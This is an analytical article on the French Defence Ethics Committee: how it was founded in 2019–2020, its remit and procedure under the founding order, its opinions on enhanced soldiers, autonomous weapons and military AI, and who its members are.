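# The French Defence Ethics Committee: founding, mandate and membership

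## How the committee came to be founded, 2019–2020

The Defence Ethics Committee (Comité d'éthique de la défense) is a standing body of 18 people that advises the French armed forces minister on ethical questions, especially those raised by new military technology. Officers, lawyers, engineers, doctors and academics sit on it. It gives its advice in non-binding written opinions (avis). By December 2025 it had delivered seven, all public, according to its chair, Bernard Pêcheur, in a hearing before deputies transcribed in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission de la défense nationale et des forces armées* (2025).

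### The offices around the committee

The armed forces minister is the politician who runs the ministère des Armées. French legal texts often call the same office "minister of defence", and both titles appear in the order that founded the committee.

Three senior figures work directly under the minister, and each may put questions to the committee. The chief of the defence staff (chef d'état-major des armées) is the country's highest-ranking officer and commands its military operations. The head of the DGA (Direction générale de l'armement) runs the agency that buys the forces' equipment. In December 2019, for instance, it ordered eight diving-support boats for the navy and received five small ground robots for the army, according to the Ministère des Armées newsletter *Actu Défense* (2020). The secretary-general for administration manages money, staff, property and legal affairs.

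The committee is attached to the inspectors general of the armed forces, a small group of very senior generals and admirals who carry out inspections and studies for the minister. Pêcheur made his career at the Council of State (Conseil d'État), which is France's highest administrative court and also advises the government on law. The Council has no formal part in the committee.

### From the Saclay speech to the founding order

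The committee began as one item in a plan for military AI. In March 2018 President Emmanuel Macron had announced a national AI strategy with defence among its four priority fields, beside health, transport and the environment. A year later, on 5 April 2019, the armed forces minister Florence Parly went to Saclay, the research campus south of Paris, to present the defence part. Most of her speech, published as Parly (2019), *Intelligence artificielle et défense*, concerned money, people and equipment. She promised €100 million a year from 2019 to 2025 for core AI work, a coordinating team of about ten experts in the ministry's innovation agency, and a network of 200 AI specialists by 2023. She named six priorities for investment:

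- support for decisions and planning
- intelligence
- "collaborative combat", in which aircraft, tanks, ships and drones share data and act together
- robotics
- operations in cyberspace
- logistics and maintenance

Parly then set three principles for all of it. The first was that the forces would respect international law, which she said meant using proportionate force on the battlefield, distinguishing combatants from non-combatants, and causing as little collateral damage as possible. The second was that people would keep sufficient control over the machines, meaning, she explained, that people would define and approve a system's rules of operation, use and engagement. The third was that command would remain responsible at all times, however automated the weapon. She announced a stricter legal review of new weapons to support the first principle, and an ethics committee to support all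 three over the long run.

At Saclay, she described a broader role for the committee than it was eventually given. It was to make sure "every day" that the ministry kept to the three principles, and to inform the ministry's thinking as new uses of AI appeared. It would deal first with emerging technology, but others could bring it questions about the changing profession of arms and new areas of conflict. People from the ministry would test their ideas against those of outsiders from science, philosophy, law and history. The committee would also exchange views with the Comité consultatif national d'éthique, the national advisory committee best known for its work on bioethics.

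Parly signed the founding order on 17 July 2019, and the ministry published it the next day as *Arrêté portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense* (Ministère des Armées, 2019). Its first article creates the committee and tasks it with contributing to reflection and making useful proposals or recommendations on ethics. Nothing in it mentions checking whether anyone keeps to the three principles. The committee can still comment on a planned weapon that seems to breach them if the question comes up, but it has no duty to look for such weapons, and nobody has to show them to it.

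The ministry nonetheless kept promising supervision in its publicity. After the Saclay speech, Parly had assigned a task force to write out the strategy in full. The team delivered its report in July and the ministry released a public version in September, according to SDQuébec's *Publication du rapport du ministère des Armées sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2019). In that version, the Ministère des Armées' *Rapport de la Task Force IA* (2019), the committee is still to "watch over" respect for the principles. In December, more than four months after the order had given the committee a narrower task, Parly used much the same words in an English-language article for the trade paper Defense News, reposted as Parly (2019), *France's armed forces minister*.

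### What the task force added

In the report, the Ministère des Armées set out four lines of work for an ethical and legal framework: the committee, training to make staff aware of AI's risks, technical safeguards, and international standards. The technical safeguards are the most concrete. For each use of AI, engineers are to start with a risk analysis at the design stage and set a "right level" of trust and robustness according to how critical the function is. The result may rule out some techniques or require a human to approve certain steps.

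The task force also recommended that the committee's membership balance credibility against operational effectiveness, that the committee be able to take up questions on its own initiative, and that its opinions be public unless the subject was confidential. The founding order is more restrictive on publication, which it leaves to the minister.

The report also helps explain why the ministry wanted such a body. It ranked the United States and China as AI superpowers and put France in a "second circle" with countries such as Germany, the United Kingdom and Israel. It noted that some American companies' reluctance to work with the Pentagon had already disrupted projects, and cited the Google employees who petitioned against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military imagery. In her Saclay speech, Parly had mentioned unease among developers and said she hoped to hire 200 of them. She did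 not connect the two, but a ministry that needs to recruit wary developers has a practical reason to show that it takes ethics seriously.

### Created in 2019, launched in 2020

The task force still described the committee as something to be set up by the end of 2019, which is accurate if "set up" means finding members and starting work. Parly named the 18 members in December. An early copy of the Ministère des Armées' *Liste des membres du comité d'éthique de la défense* carries a request not to pass it on, because the ministry had not yet announced the members. Parly convened them in Paris on 10 January 2020 and launched their work.

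Parly created the committee by signed order on 17 July 2019, nearly six months before it first met. Many accounts mistake the ceremony of 10 January 2020 for its creation. Pierre Bourgois gave that date in a 2021 brief for IRSEM, the ministry's strategic research institute. Pêcheur, who has chaired the committee since 2020, gave deputies the right year in 2025. The difference matters for the comparison with other countries below, because an American board published its advice on military AI between the order and the first meeting.

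### Parly's reasons

At the launch, Parly explained more fully why the ministry needed a committee. Her speech, Parly (2020), *Lancement du comité d'éthique de la Défense*, starts from the view that French forces already fight ethically. She said that she did not wish to revisit the past or the present, and the committee was to look ahead.

Her first argument was about technology. She said that machines had so far helped people push back their natural limits, but that future ones would remove those limits altogether. She was referring to implants and drugs that change a soldier's body or mind, and to autonomous machines and machine learning, which raise the question of what role is left for humans. She thought the older questions of distinction and proportionality still applied but no longer covered all the issues.

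Her next reason was that conflict was spreading into areas where the law has many grey zones. Where there was no law, she expected "temptations" and tensions, and said ethics would have to guide decisions instead. At his hearing, Pêcheur named the areas as cyberspace, outer space, the information sphere and the electromagnetic spectrum. These gaps in the law are the better argument for a standing body, because the lawyers who already review new weapons can do so only where there are rules to apply. However, the committee's opinions are not binding, which makes them a weak substitute for law where none exists.

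The last reason was political. Parly wanted France to be able to give considered answers to "attacks" on military AI, which she said were already happening, notably at European and international level. She almost certainly meant criticism, since the remark comes in a passage on "killer robots", the popular name for fully autonomous lethal weapons. France had raised the issue of these weapons at the United Nations in 2013, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of arms. It rejected the weapons but also opposed banning them in advance, a position it needed to explain. The task force complained that these weapons had taken over the whole ethical debate. Parly told the members that, thanks to them, the ministry could take hold of this debate, and that France's influence would grow in Europe and beyond.

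From its first day, the committee's role was to help defend French policy as well as examine it. These roles can be compatible if the members are free to find the policy wrong. But Parly had already answered the most contested question. In the speech where she asked for the members' first thoughts on autonomous weapons, she restated that France would never leave a life-or-death decision to a machine that acted fully autonomously and escaped all human control. Macron had taken this position before her, and at Saclay she had joked that the Terminator would not march in the Bastille Day parade.

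The promise gave up little militarily, since she had also said at Saclay that such weapons did not exist in any theatre of operations and were of no operational interest to a state that obeys international law. She left open how much autonomy a weapon may have short of that limit, and this question gave the committee substantial work.

### Was France first?

Parly also said at Saclay that France would be the first major military power to give itself a permanent structure for reflection on the ethics of new defence technologies, and at the launch she said that it now was. The claim holds against the American and British records, but only if it is read exactly as she phrased it.

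The Americans had ethical advice on AI before the French did. *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (Washington Technology, 2026) described the Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advised the Pentagon's leaders on technology, as "decade-old" in early 2026, which makes it some years older than the French committee. The US defence secretary asked the board in 2018 to recommend ethical principles for AI, and it issued them on 31 October 2019 (Klare, 2019, *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*). The study took 15 months, so it began in the summer of 2018, well before the Saclay speech.

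The Defense Innovation Board's work on its *AI Principles* was also more open than anything in the French founding order, which closes the committee's sessions to the public. Board members held two public listening sessions and three expert round tables, heard more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comment. They proposed that military AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. According to The Diplomat's *US Department of Defense Adopts Artificial Intelligence Ethical Principles* (2020), on 24 February 2020 the Pentagon adopted principles based on their advice. This was six weeks after the French launch.

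The United States had no permanent body devoted to ethics. The board's general field was innovation, and its ethical study was a single assignment limited to AI, which left out subjects such as enhanced soldiers. The board did recommend a senior steering committee to make sure that the Pentagon's AI projects followed the principles. This is close to the supervising role that Parly had promised at Saclay and then left out of her order. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the board's merger with another advisory board, according to the US War Department's *War Department Boards Merge to Form New Science, Technology and Innovation Board* (2026).

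The British panel is more like the French committee, but it came later. Britain's Ministry of Defence (2020) drew up terms of reference for an AI Ethics Advisory Panel in April 2020, three months after the French launch. The terms limited the panel to AI, made membership by invitation and named the ministry's top official as chair. The panel first met on 1 March 2021. According to the minutes, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (Ministry of Defence, 2021), it was to be a "permanent and ongoing source of scrutiny" with no decision-making power.

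The panel has met less often than planned. At the first meeting, officials told members to expect quarterly meetings, which would have meant about twenty by the end of 2025. The meeting on 3 December 2025 was the eleventh. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that members asked to meet more often and that the ministry had yet to confirm a future chair. Unlike the French committee, the panel does not write its own opinions. One member told the House of Lords in 2023 that "so far" it had only received drafts and given feedback, as quoted in Drone Wars' *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee* (2023).

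Two French writers backed Parly's claim in 2021. Bourgois found no equivalent among the main powers at the time, and Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer (2021), in *A French Opinion on the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, knew of no other major military power with a committee playing such a role inside its defence ministry. Neither was disinterested, since Bourgois was writing for the ministry's institute and Jeangène Vilmer directed that institute and sat on the committee. They also may not have known about the British panel, which had been at work for three months when Jeangène Vilmer's article appeared in June 2021. At the panel's first meeting, officials had put off announcing its existence.

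## What the committee may examine and how it produces an opinion

The founding order, as the Ministère des Armées published it, has ten articles. They determine what the committee may discuss, who may ask it questions and who controls publication. The order leaves much of the working method to internal rules, which the committee writes itself. It does not require the committee to publish them.

### The remit

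Besides the general task of reflecting on ethics and making proposals, Article 1 names two fields in particular: the ethical issues raised by new military technology, and changes in the "profession of arms" (métier des armes), a French term for soldiering as a calling with its own duties. Because "in particular" (notamment) makes these fields examples, the remit can also include questions outside them.

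The same article bars the committee from dealing with matters directly linked to the conduct of the forces' operations, or with pending litigation that involves the ministry. Members can therefore advise on the safeguards that a partially autonomous weapon needs, but they cannot examine whether a commander used one properly in a particular strike. If someone sues the ministry over that strike, the litigation exclusion also applies until the courts have finished with the case.

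There are good reasons for both exclusions. Commanders and judges already answer for those decisions, and an advisory body that commented on a live operation or an open case could interfere with it. But the exclusions leave the committee with no guaranteed way to compare its principles with what French forces do in the field. When it recommended in 2021 that the forces report back on their use of partially autonomous weapons, it wanted the reports to go to operational staff and the competent technical and legal authorities, and did not ask to receive them itself.

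According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), Pêcheur told deputies that the committee's job was to spell out new ethical challenges, offer options to those in authority, inform citizens, and help the forces stay superior in combat without giving up their values. He said Parly had not created it to punish wrongdoing or to cover blind spots in the forces' ethical and legal framework.

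### Who may ask

Under Article 2, the minister may refer questions to the committee. The three senior officials directly below the minister may also do so, but only within their own fields, so the head of the DGA could ask about a weapon in development but not about military discipline. Members of Parliament, serving soldiers and outside groups cannot refer questions.

The committee can also take up a question itself if its chair so decides. This is the only route for a subject that none of the four office-holders wants to raise, and the order gives the other 17 members no way to start an inquiry by vote. Parly described this power more broadly in her launch speech, telling the members that they could refer a question to themselves whenever they judged it necessary.

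### From question to opinion

When a question arrives, the chair decides whether to put it on the agenda. The file then goes to the technical section. The chair picks the section's seven members, who elect their own president by a majority of the votes cast. They "instruct" the file, a term French courts use for assembling the facts and arguments before a decision. The section may also handle other files that reach the committee, under conditions that the order leaves to internal rules. The order alone does not make clear what the section can do without the full committee.

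The committee may also set up working groups. These groups, the technical section and the full committee can hear anyone whose evidence would help them, but they have no power to summon witnesses or demand documents. They therefore depend on the voluntary cooperation of a weapon's developers to learn how it works.

Article 3 authorises members to see any classified information their work requires, a right that most outside ethicists lack. The defence code's ordinary rule still applies, so they need both a security clearance and a need to know. At the launch, Parly said that all the members had clearance or were getting it, and that she expected "real freedom" of tone and thought from them in return. Members can therefore discuss a secret programme in detail, but they cannot put what they learn into a public opinion, and readers cannot tell how much of the committee's reasoning rests on evidence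 that stayed secret.

The full committee then deliberates in private, with at least two-thirds of its members (12 of 18) present. The order sets no voting majority or deadline and does not provide for dissenting opinions.

The committee sends its finished opinion to the minister, who decides whether to publish it. Under Article 8, the minister may withhold an opinion for any reason and need not explain why. The order also does not require the minister to reply or to say which recommendations the ministry will follow, though the minister may choose to do so. After the opinion on autonomous weapons, for instance, the trade site ActuIA reported that Parly would comment once her departments had studied the conclusions.

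Ministers have published all seven opinions, and Pêcheur said these had also gone to the minister's senior subordinates. This is a good record, but it rests on custom, and a minister who received a hostile opinion could end the practice without amending the order.

### The first two assignments

Parly gave the committee its first two questions on the day she launched it, 10 January 2020. One concerned the "enhanced" or "augmented" soldier, whose physical or mental abilities have been improved by technology or drugs. She asked how far the forces could raise a soldier's psychological resilience before they encroached on free will, and at what point a physical change became too irreversible to accept. She also asked what this meant for a medical profession whose first purpose is to repair. She wanted first responses within four months. The other question was which ethical rules should apply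 to autonomous weapons, and she wanted "first orientations" on it by the summer.

The committee delivered its opinion on the enhanced soldier in September 2020, eight months after the request. Parly had asked only for first responses by May, and the members may have given her some privately, so the September date does not show that they missed the deadline. France's first Covid-19 lockdown took up most of the last two months before that deadline.

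About another two and a half months passed before the public could read the opinion. The ministry released it on 4 December 2020 at an online defence innovation forum, according to the IRSEM brief by Bourgois. The press release that CNN (2020) quoted came out the following Tuesday. Parly spoke at the forum and, according to the speech text published by the Ministère des Armées, called the round table there the culmination of the work she had assigned in January. The article on publication thus let her decide when to publish as well as whether to, and she used that control to present the opinion in her own words at an event her ministry had chosen.

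The committee took longer to produce its opinion on autonomous weapons, which is dated 29 April 2021, more than 15 months after the referral. The *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) also describes the committee's work more fully. Members began with the law that governs French forces, including the Constitution, the Geneva Conventions and the war crimes articles of the penal code. They also reviewed published work, including a fact-finding report that two deputies had completed in July 2020, and met experts and "competent authorities".

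The committee then built what it called an analysis grid instead of assessing weapons one by one. The grid sorts weapons by their degree of autonomy, then covers why and when the forces might use the partially autonomous ones and with what safeguards. The committee refused to limit the study to a fixed period, because the technology changes fast while a weapon system can last for decades. A general test suits a committee that meets in private and cannot comment on operations, because officials can apply it to weapons that the members will never see. One appendix lists questions for officials to work through when they acquire such a weapon.

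The opinion has five appendices, covering legal texts, definitions, principles agreed at the United Nations and the questions for acquisition. None reproduces the referral letter or lists the people the committee met. Outsiders can see which laws the members consulted, but cannot check whether they heard critics of autonomous weapons as well as the officials and engineers who work on them.

### How the committee reshapes a question

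A referral gives the committee a subject, and the members decide its scope. They have done so in every opinion whose request is on record, mostly by narrowing the question.

The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) starts from the observation that weapons, protective equipment and physical training have always "augmented" fighters in a broad sense. It sets most of these aside, including night-vision goggles and exoskeletons, to concentrate on methods that cross the body's barrier, such as implants, drugs and some vaccines.

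The committee changed the wording of the question it was asked about autonomous weapons. Parly's request concerned "autonomous lethal weapon systems", but the members answered on the "integration of autonomy" into lethal weapon systems. They argued that no machine sets its own rules as a person does, and they took care to remove words that made machines sound human. The new wording shifted the focus from fully autonomous weapons, which France had already rejected, to partially autonomous ones, on which its policy was still undecided.

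The Defence Ethics Committee also left out decision-support software that does not itself release a weapon. This is its most debatable exclusion, because a program that recommends targets to a hurried officer can influence who dies almost as much as one that fires, and in 2021 such programs were a more immediate prospect than fully autonomous weapons. The committee anticipated this objection, saying that it would gain nothing from studying the two together and suggesting that it could return to decision aids later.

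It did so within a year. Parly had already asked for an opinion on the "digital environment of the combatant" on 18 January 2021, three months before the members finished with autonomous weapons. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'environnement numérique des combattants* (2022) is broader than the request might suggest, covering soldiers' own phones, messaging accounts and smart watches as well as decision aids. But the members judged that offensive cyber operations and influence campaigns lay outside the referral. They also left out the environmental footprint of military computing, which they thought inseparable from the ministry's wider environmental policy. None of the seven opinions takes offensive cyber operations as its main subject, although Parly and Pêcheur have both cited new areas of conflict as a reason for having a committee.

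The wording of a request can affect whom an opinion covers. The committee excluded the gendarmerie, a police force with military status that the interior ministry has managed since 2009, from its opinion on autonomous weapons, citing the terms of its assignment. A year later, it included the gendarmerie in its opinion on digital tools.

For the digital opinion, the members also visited military units and drew on work by officers at the École de guerre, the French staff college, and by GEODE, a research centre that the ministry supports. GEODE's director, Frédérick Douzet, was on the committee at the time. The committee's *Avis sur l'usage des technologies d'intelligence artificielle par les forces armées*, its next opinion for which the request is known, also followed hearings and visits. The minister had asked about "artificial intelligence and defence", and the committee again chose a narrower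 title, on the use of AI by the armed forces.

### The seven opinions

The table lists the opinions in the order used in the committee's annexes. For several opinions, only the latest possible publication date is known, and the table marks these dates with "by". The opinion on autonomous weapons was public by June 2021, when Jeangène Vilmer wrote about it. Deputies questioned Pêcheur on the space opinion in June 2023, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 89* (2023). The other "by" dates come from later opinions, whose annexes describe the earlier ones as available online, and from Pêcheur's statement in December 2025. A dash marks unknown information.

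| Subject | Referred by | Date of referral | Date of opinion | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The enhanced soldier | Minister | 10 January 2020 | September 2020 | 4 December 2020 |
| Autonomy in lethal weapon systems | Minister | 10 January 2020 | 29 April 2021 | By June 2021 |
| The digital environment of combatants | Minister | 18 January 2021 | 13 April 2022 | By May 2024 |
| Ethics in military training | — | — | 2022 | By May 2024 |
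| The ethics of space defence | — | — | 2022 | By June 2023 |
| Civilians in a global defence strategy | — | — | 31 May 2024 | By January 2025 |
| Use of AI by the armed forces | Minister | — | January 2025 | By December 2025 |

All four known referrals came from the minister. The three senior officials may have requested one of the other opinions, but there is no sign that they did. The opinion most likely to be a self-referral is the Comité d'éthique de la défense's *La place des acteurs civils dans une stratégie de défense globale* (2024). Its summary and preamble explain why the role of civilians in war has become a pressing question but do not mention a request, whereas the opinions on autonomous weapons, digital tools and AI each record one from the minister. This omission is only weak evidence of a self-referral. The 2024 opinion also states that it commits only the committee.

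Where both dates are known, the committee has taken eight to 15 months to produce an opinion. This is too slow for advice on an urgent purchase, though reasonable for general principles. The members have tried to keep their work current by asking for regular reviews: about every ten years for the enhanced soldier, according to Bourgois, and whenever necessary for autonomous weapons and digital tools. They also describe their opinion on AI as a sequel to those on autonomous weapons and digital tools.

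Pêcheur told deputies that the next opinion would deal with high-intensity warfare, meaning large-scale fighting against a well-armed enemy. That opinion does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, nearly two years after the opinion on AI.

### Attached to the generals, advising the minister

Article 1 attaches the committee to the inspectors general of the armed forces, but under Article 8 its opinions go to the minister. The attachment looks mainly administrative, since the order gives the inspectors no right to refer questions to the committee or to amend or block its opinions. The order creates no secretariat, and the only money it mentions is for members' travel and accommodation, so the committee must rely on the ministry for any other support.

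The committee is housed with the inspectors general, who work for the minister. This is a better place for it than the DGA or the defence staff, which run the programmes and write the doctrine it is most likely to question. Even so, a body that is supposed to bring in outside views sits among generals and admirals, and its vice-chair must be a general officer. An outsider could reasonably wonder how freely it would criticise their profession. The minister's power over publication is probably the greater constraint, because it applies to every opinion, whatever the members' attitude to the inspectors general.

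### Only the use of arms?

The limits of the committee's remit are also uncertain in practice. At the December 2025 hearing, the deputy Alexandra Martin asked how the committee viewed the private lives of gendarmes, who often live in barracks with their families, sometimes in direct view of their superiors. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Pêcheur answered that this was more a matter of balancing work and private life than of ethics, and that the committee could deal "exclusively" with questions linked to the use of arms.

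Article 1 contains no such limit. It lists changes in the profession of arms as a separate field, and a soldier's profession involves more than using weapons. Pêcheur's statement is also hard to reconcile with the committee's work under his chairmanship. The opinion on digital tools discusses soldiers' privacy, their contact with their families and the morale of the troops. The opinion on civilians goes further, proposing that every pupil visit a national memorial site or attend a patriotic ceremony before leaving school, and that trainee senior civil servants serve in a military unit. By then the committee had expanded the description of its task in its annexes to include changes in the nature of conflict, as well as in military technology and the military function.

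Pêcheur was answering on the spot, and he may have meant only that the committee should not take up a subject that another body already covers. Earlier in the hearing he had defined military ethics as the forces' traditional values together with the rules that guide or limit the use of armed force. He had distinguished it from the "military condition", which covers soldiers' duties, material situation and morale. A separate body, the Haut Comité d'évaluation de la condition militaire, reports on that subject, and Pêcheur used to chair it.

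This division of labour is sensible, but it comes from the chair rather than the order. Since the chair sets the agenda and alone decides on self-referrals, his reading of the remit has much the same effect as a rule. If he considers privacy in barracks outside the committee's field, the members are unlikely to examine it unless the minister or one of the three senior officials asks them to.

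## The chair and the members

The minister appoints all 18 members of the committee. Under Article 3 of the founding order, as the Ministère des Armées published it, they serve for three years, and the minister may renew each term once. The article divides up the seats as follows:

- a chair, who must not be in active service at the ministry
- a vice-chair, who must be either a serving inspector general of the armed forces or a general in the "second section", the status of generals who have left active service but remain liable to recall
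- four members whom the chief of the defence staff proposes
- two members whom the head of the DGA proposes
- two members whom the secretary-general for administration proposes
- two members for whom the order names no proposer
- six "qualified" people, whom the minister chooses for their professional, scientific or academic skills

Eight seats require a proposal from an office-holder, so the minister can reject a candidate for these seats but should not be able to appoint anyone the relevant office-holder has not proposed. The inspectors general also influenced the selection in 2019, although the order gives them no role in it. At the launch, Parly thanked them and the three office-holders for helping to bring the members together.

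Only the chair has to come from outside the ministry, and even the chair may have retired from it. The order would allow the minister to give all six "qualified" seats to ministry employees, although these are the obvious seats for outsiders. The ministry's published lists do not show which kind of seat each member holds.

Under Article 4, someone who replaces a member partway through a term is appointed for a full three years. The order does not specify whether the minister may dismiss a member early. It also has no rule on conflicts of interest, though the committee's internal rules may contain one.

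### Bernard Pêcheur

Pêcheur had a long career in senior posts in the French administration before he joined the committee. From 1989 to 1994 he ran the directorate that oversees the civil service, and he was later secretary-general of the finance ministry. He also presided over the Council of State's administration section, one of several that examine the government's draft laws and decrees.

He already knew the armed forces well. Between 2010 and 2018 he was vice-president and then president of the Haut Comité d'évaluation de la condition militaire (HCECM). He is also a colonel in the gendarmerie's volunteer citizen reserve.

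His best-known work on military law concerned soldiers' right to associate. In October 2014 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France in two cases on the subject, and that December Pêcheur delivered a report to the French president. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript of his 2025 hearing, he said the rulings could seem to require France to allow military trade unions, but did not actually do so. Parliament kept unions out of the forces, but in July 2015 it gave soldiers the right to join professional associations with a special status.

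At the hearing, Pêcheur linked the refusal of unions to the constitutional principle of "necessary free disposal of the armed force", which means that the state must always be able to count on its forces. He derived the principle from Articles 5, 15, 20 and 21 of the Constitution. The Comité d'éthique de la défense's *Avis sur l'éthique de la défense spatiale* (2022) cites the same principle and articles to explain why military operations in space must stay under military command. This is the kind of reasoning to expect from a committee chaired by Pêcheur, but any French public lawyer could have supplied it, because the Constitutional Council had recognised the principle in 2014 and 2015.

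Pêcheur has also defended his own independence. He told deputies that he had twice resigned from senior posts, at the civil service directorate and at the finance ministry, because he disagreed with government policy in his field, and that he would not hesitate to do so again. He was answering a question about sexual violence in the forces, not about the ethics committee. Sébastien Lecornu, then the armed forces minister, appointed him to chair the body that monitors the ministry's programme against such violence, a post he has held since 2024.

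The resignations are evidence of character, though Pêcheur is the only source for the reasons. His second job complicates this judgement because it gives him a stake in the success of a ministry programme. At the hearing he defended the programme warmly and insisted that the armed forces were "not the problem". He also said that, before Lecornu gave him the job, the two had spoken only a few times, in his role as chair of the ethics committee. This suggests that he was not a political ally of the minister, but also that the chair and the minister had little direct contact.

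### Bentégeat and Thorette

The first vice-chair, General Henri Bentégeat, had been President Jacques Chirac's personal military chief of staff from 1999 to 2002 and chief of the defence staff, the highest post in the French forces, from 2002 to 2006. Parly told the members that Bentégeat's and Pêcheur's personalities and experience were the best guarantee of thorough work.

General Bernard Thorette, a member since 2020, succeeded him as vice-chair in 2023. Thorette led the army from 2002 to 2006, the same years that Bentégeat was chief of the defence staff. From 2008 to 2013 he held one of the temporary posts that the Council of State reserves for people with experience elsewhere. He also led the study for a monument to soldiers killed in operations abroad. The masthead of Inflexions, a review that the army publishes, lists him as one of three founding members.

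Both men can speak to the forces with an authority that no academic has. They also spent their careers in the forces, whose future weapons and practices the committee examines. Under the order, any vice-chair will have this background, and the vice-chair stands in when the chair is absent.

### The first 18 members

The table lists each of the first members once, under the main post given in the Ministère des Armées' original list. Anyone with a military rank counts as an officer. This includes Gostiaux, because armament engineers have military status. The last column shows who was still on the ministry's 2025 list.

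| Background | Member | Post or career at appointment | Still listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving officer | Michel Gostiaux | Armament engineer at the DGA's centre for information technology | Yes |
| Serving officer | Laurent Hermann | Rear admiral and specialist in submarine operations | No |
| Serving officer | Aurélie Lecam | Military lawyer who had advised on operations | Yes |
| Serving officer | Bruno Paupy | Air force colonel and former commander of a drone squadron | Yes |
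| Serving officer | Philippe Rouanet de Berchoux | Military doctor and inspector general of the health service | No |
| Retired officer | Henri Bentégeat | Former chief of the defence staff | No |
| Retired officer | Bernard Thorette | Former army chief of staff | Yes |
| Civilian official | Guillaume Schlumberger | Ministry director for defence strategy and counter-proliferation | Yes |
| Civilian official | Cathy Thilly-Soussan | Financial, legal and ethical adviser at the DGA | Yes |
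| Academic or researcher | Christine Balagué | Professor at a state business school | Yes |
| Academic or researcher | Marie-Germaine Bousser | Emeritus professor of neurology | Yes |
| Academic or researcher | Frédérick Douzet | Professor of geopolitics and director of GEODE | No |
| Academic or researcher | Hervé Drévillon | Historian at the ministry's historical service | No |
| Academic or researcher | Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer | Philosopher and lawyer, director of IRSEM | No |
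| Academic or researcher | Catherine Tessier | Researcher at ONERA, the state aerospace laboratory | Yes |
| Other | Bernard Pêcheur | Honorary section president at the Council of State | Yes |
| Other | Rose-Marie Antoine | Former head of the national veterans' office | No |
| Other | Nicolas Théry | President of the Crédit Mutuel banking confederation | Yes |

By this rule the committee began with five serving officers, two retired ones, two civilian officials, six academics or researchers and three others. It had nearly as many scholars as soldiers, but these categories don't show how many of the scholars worked for the ministry.

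Nine of the 18 members held posts in the ministry or the armed forces when Parly appointed them: the five serving officers, the two officials, Jeangène Vilmer and Drévillon. Drévillon is the hardest to classify because he was also a professor at the Sorbonne. The ministry's list gives his post at the historical service, while the opinion on space gives only his university chair, which makes him look more like an outsider.

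Tessier would be a tenth, since the ministry supervises ONERA. Bentégeat, Thorette and Antoine had previously led parts of the forces or a public body under the ministry, which brings the total to 13. Of the remaining five, Pêcheur had chaired the HCECM, and Douzet had held a research chair at the state's institute for defence studies. The official biographies of the other three, Balagué, Bousser and Théry, list no defence role.

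### Who knew about AI, and who was missing

Four of the first members had some knowledge of AI. Tessier, an engineer by training, worked in ONERA's information processing department and was its research ethics officer. She also sits on France's pilot national committee on digital ethics, according to the 2025 list from the Ministère des Armées. Balagué, who trained in statistics and management, held the "Good in Tech" research chair on responsible technology.

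Gostiaux came from the DGA centre that advises on weapons programmes involving AI and cybersecurity. Théry had led work at his bank on ethics and AI in financial jobs. The four have a useful mix of experience in research, procurement and business, but only Tessier's biography combines technical research with research ethics.

Some members also had expertise relevant to Parly's first two questions. Bousser and Rouanet de Berchoux could judge medical claims about enhanced soldiers. Paupy had commanded drone crews and Lecam had advised commanders on the law during operations, so both could say how a rule about human control might work in practice.

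Nobody on the list represented a group that campaigns for human rights or against autonomous weapons. This is a significant gap, because much of the criticism that Parly wanted France to be able to answer came from such groups. The committee can invite them to a hearing, but witnesses take no part in drafting its opinions.

The list also contained no non-commissioned officers or ordinary soldiers, the people most likely to receive an implant or a drug on someone else's decision. The HCECM reaches them by visiting units, holding round tables with soldiers of every rank and their spouses, and hearing from the professional associations, according to its *Plaquette de présentation* (2024). The ethics committee has also visited units, but its founding order does not require it to consult soldiers.

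### The changes of 2023

Eleven of the first 18 members received a second term in 2023, and seven newcomers took the other seats. Most of the newcomers closely resemble someone who left:

- Serge Barcellini, like Antoine, had run the national veterans' office.
- Walter Bruyère-Ostells, a historian, is scientific director of the historical service where Drévillon worked.
- Kévin Limonier is deputy director of GEODE, which Douzet directed.
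- Xavier Landot, like Hermann, is a rear admiral.
- Ariane Michaud, like Rouanet de Berchoux, is a military doctor.

The other two were General Hervé de Courrèges, who by 2025 directed higher military education, and Patrick Careil, a former bank chief who had also run a defence minister's private office. When Jeangène Vilmer left, the committee lost the only member the ministry described as a philosopher. No biography on the 2025 list mentions philosophy, although Parly had named it among the committee's strengths in 2020. Tessier still brings expertise in research ethics, but the loss is odd for an ethics committee and leaves it more dependent on lawyers and practitioners.

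The number of current ministry employees fell from nine to seven, again counting the historian from the historical service, but this did little to widen the membership. Including Tessier and five people who had worked for the ministry or served in the forces, 13 members still had a defence background. The three members with no defence role in their biographies were the same as in 2020.

### Who sits on it now?

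No published list appears to show the committee's membership in 2026. Parly named the first members in December 2019, so two three-year terms would have ended in December 2025. However, the committee dates the renewed membership from March 2023 in its AI opinion. If the second terms began then, they ended around March 2026.

On either reading, the 11 original members, including Pêcheur and Thorette, should have left by the spring of 2026. The seven newcomers' first terms also ended at about that time, but the minister could renew them. The order therefore required a new chair and at least ten other new members, unless the minister changed the rules or let the original members stay.

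Pêcheur was still chair when he appeared before the deputies on 17 December 2025. Jacques (2026), in *Rapport d'information portant recueil d'auditions de la commission sur la condition militaire*, gave him the same title in March 2026, but only in reprinting that hearing. No public source seems to name a successor or confirm that he stayed. Such a large turnover could help explain why the opinion on high-intensity warfare has not appeared, though there is no direct evidence of this.

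### Can these members disagree with the minister?

At the launch, Parly said that each member's expertise, in fields from philosophy and medicine to military operations, contributed to the committee's legitimacy. People who have flown drones or advised commanders can tell when a proposed safeguard would fail under pressure. Officers are also more likely to accept limits on a weapon from a committee whose vice-chair once led the army than from one made up entirely of academics.

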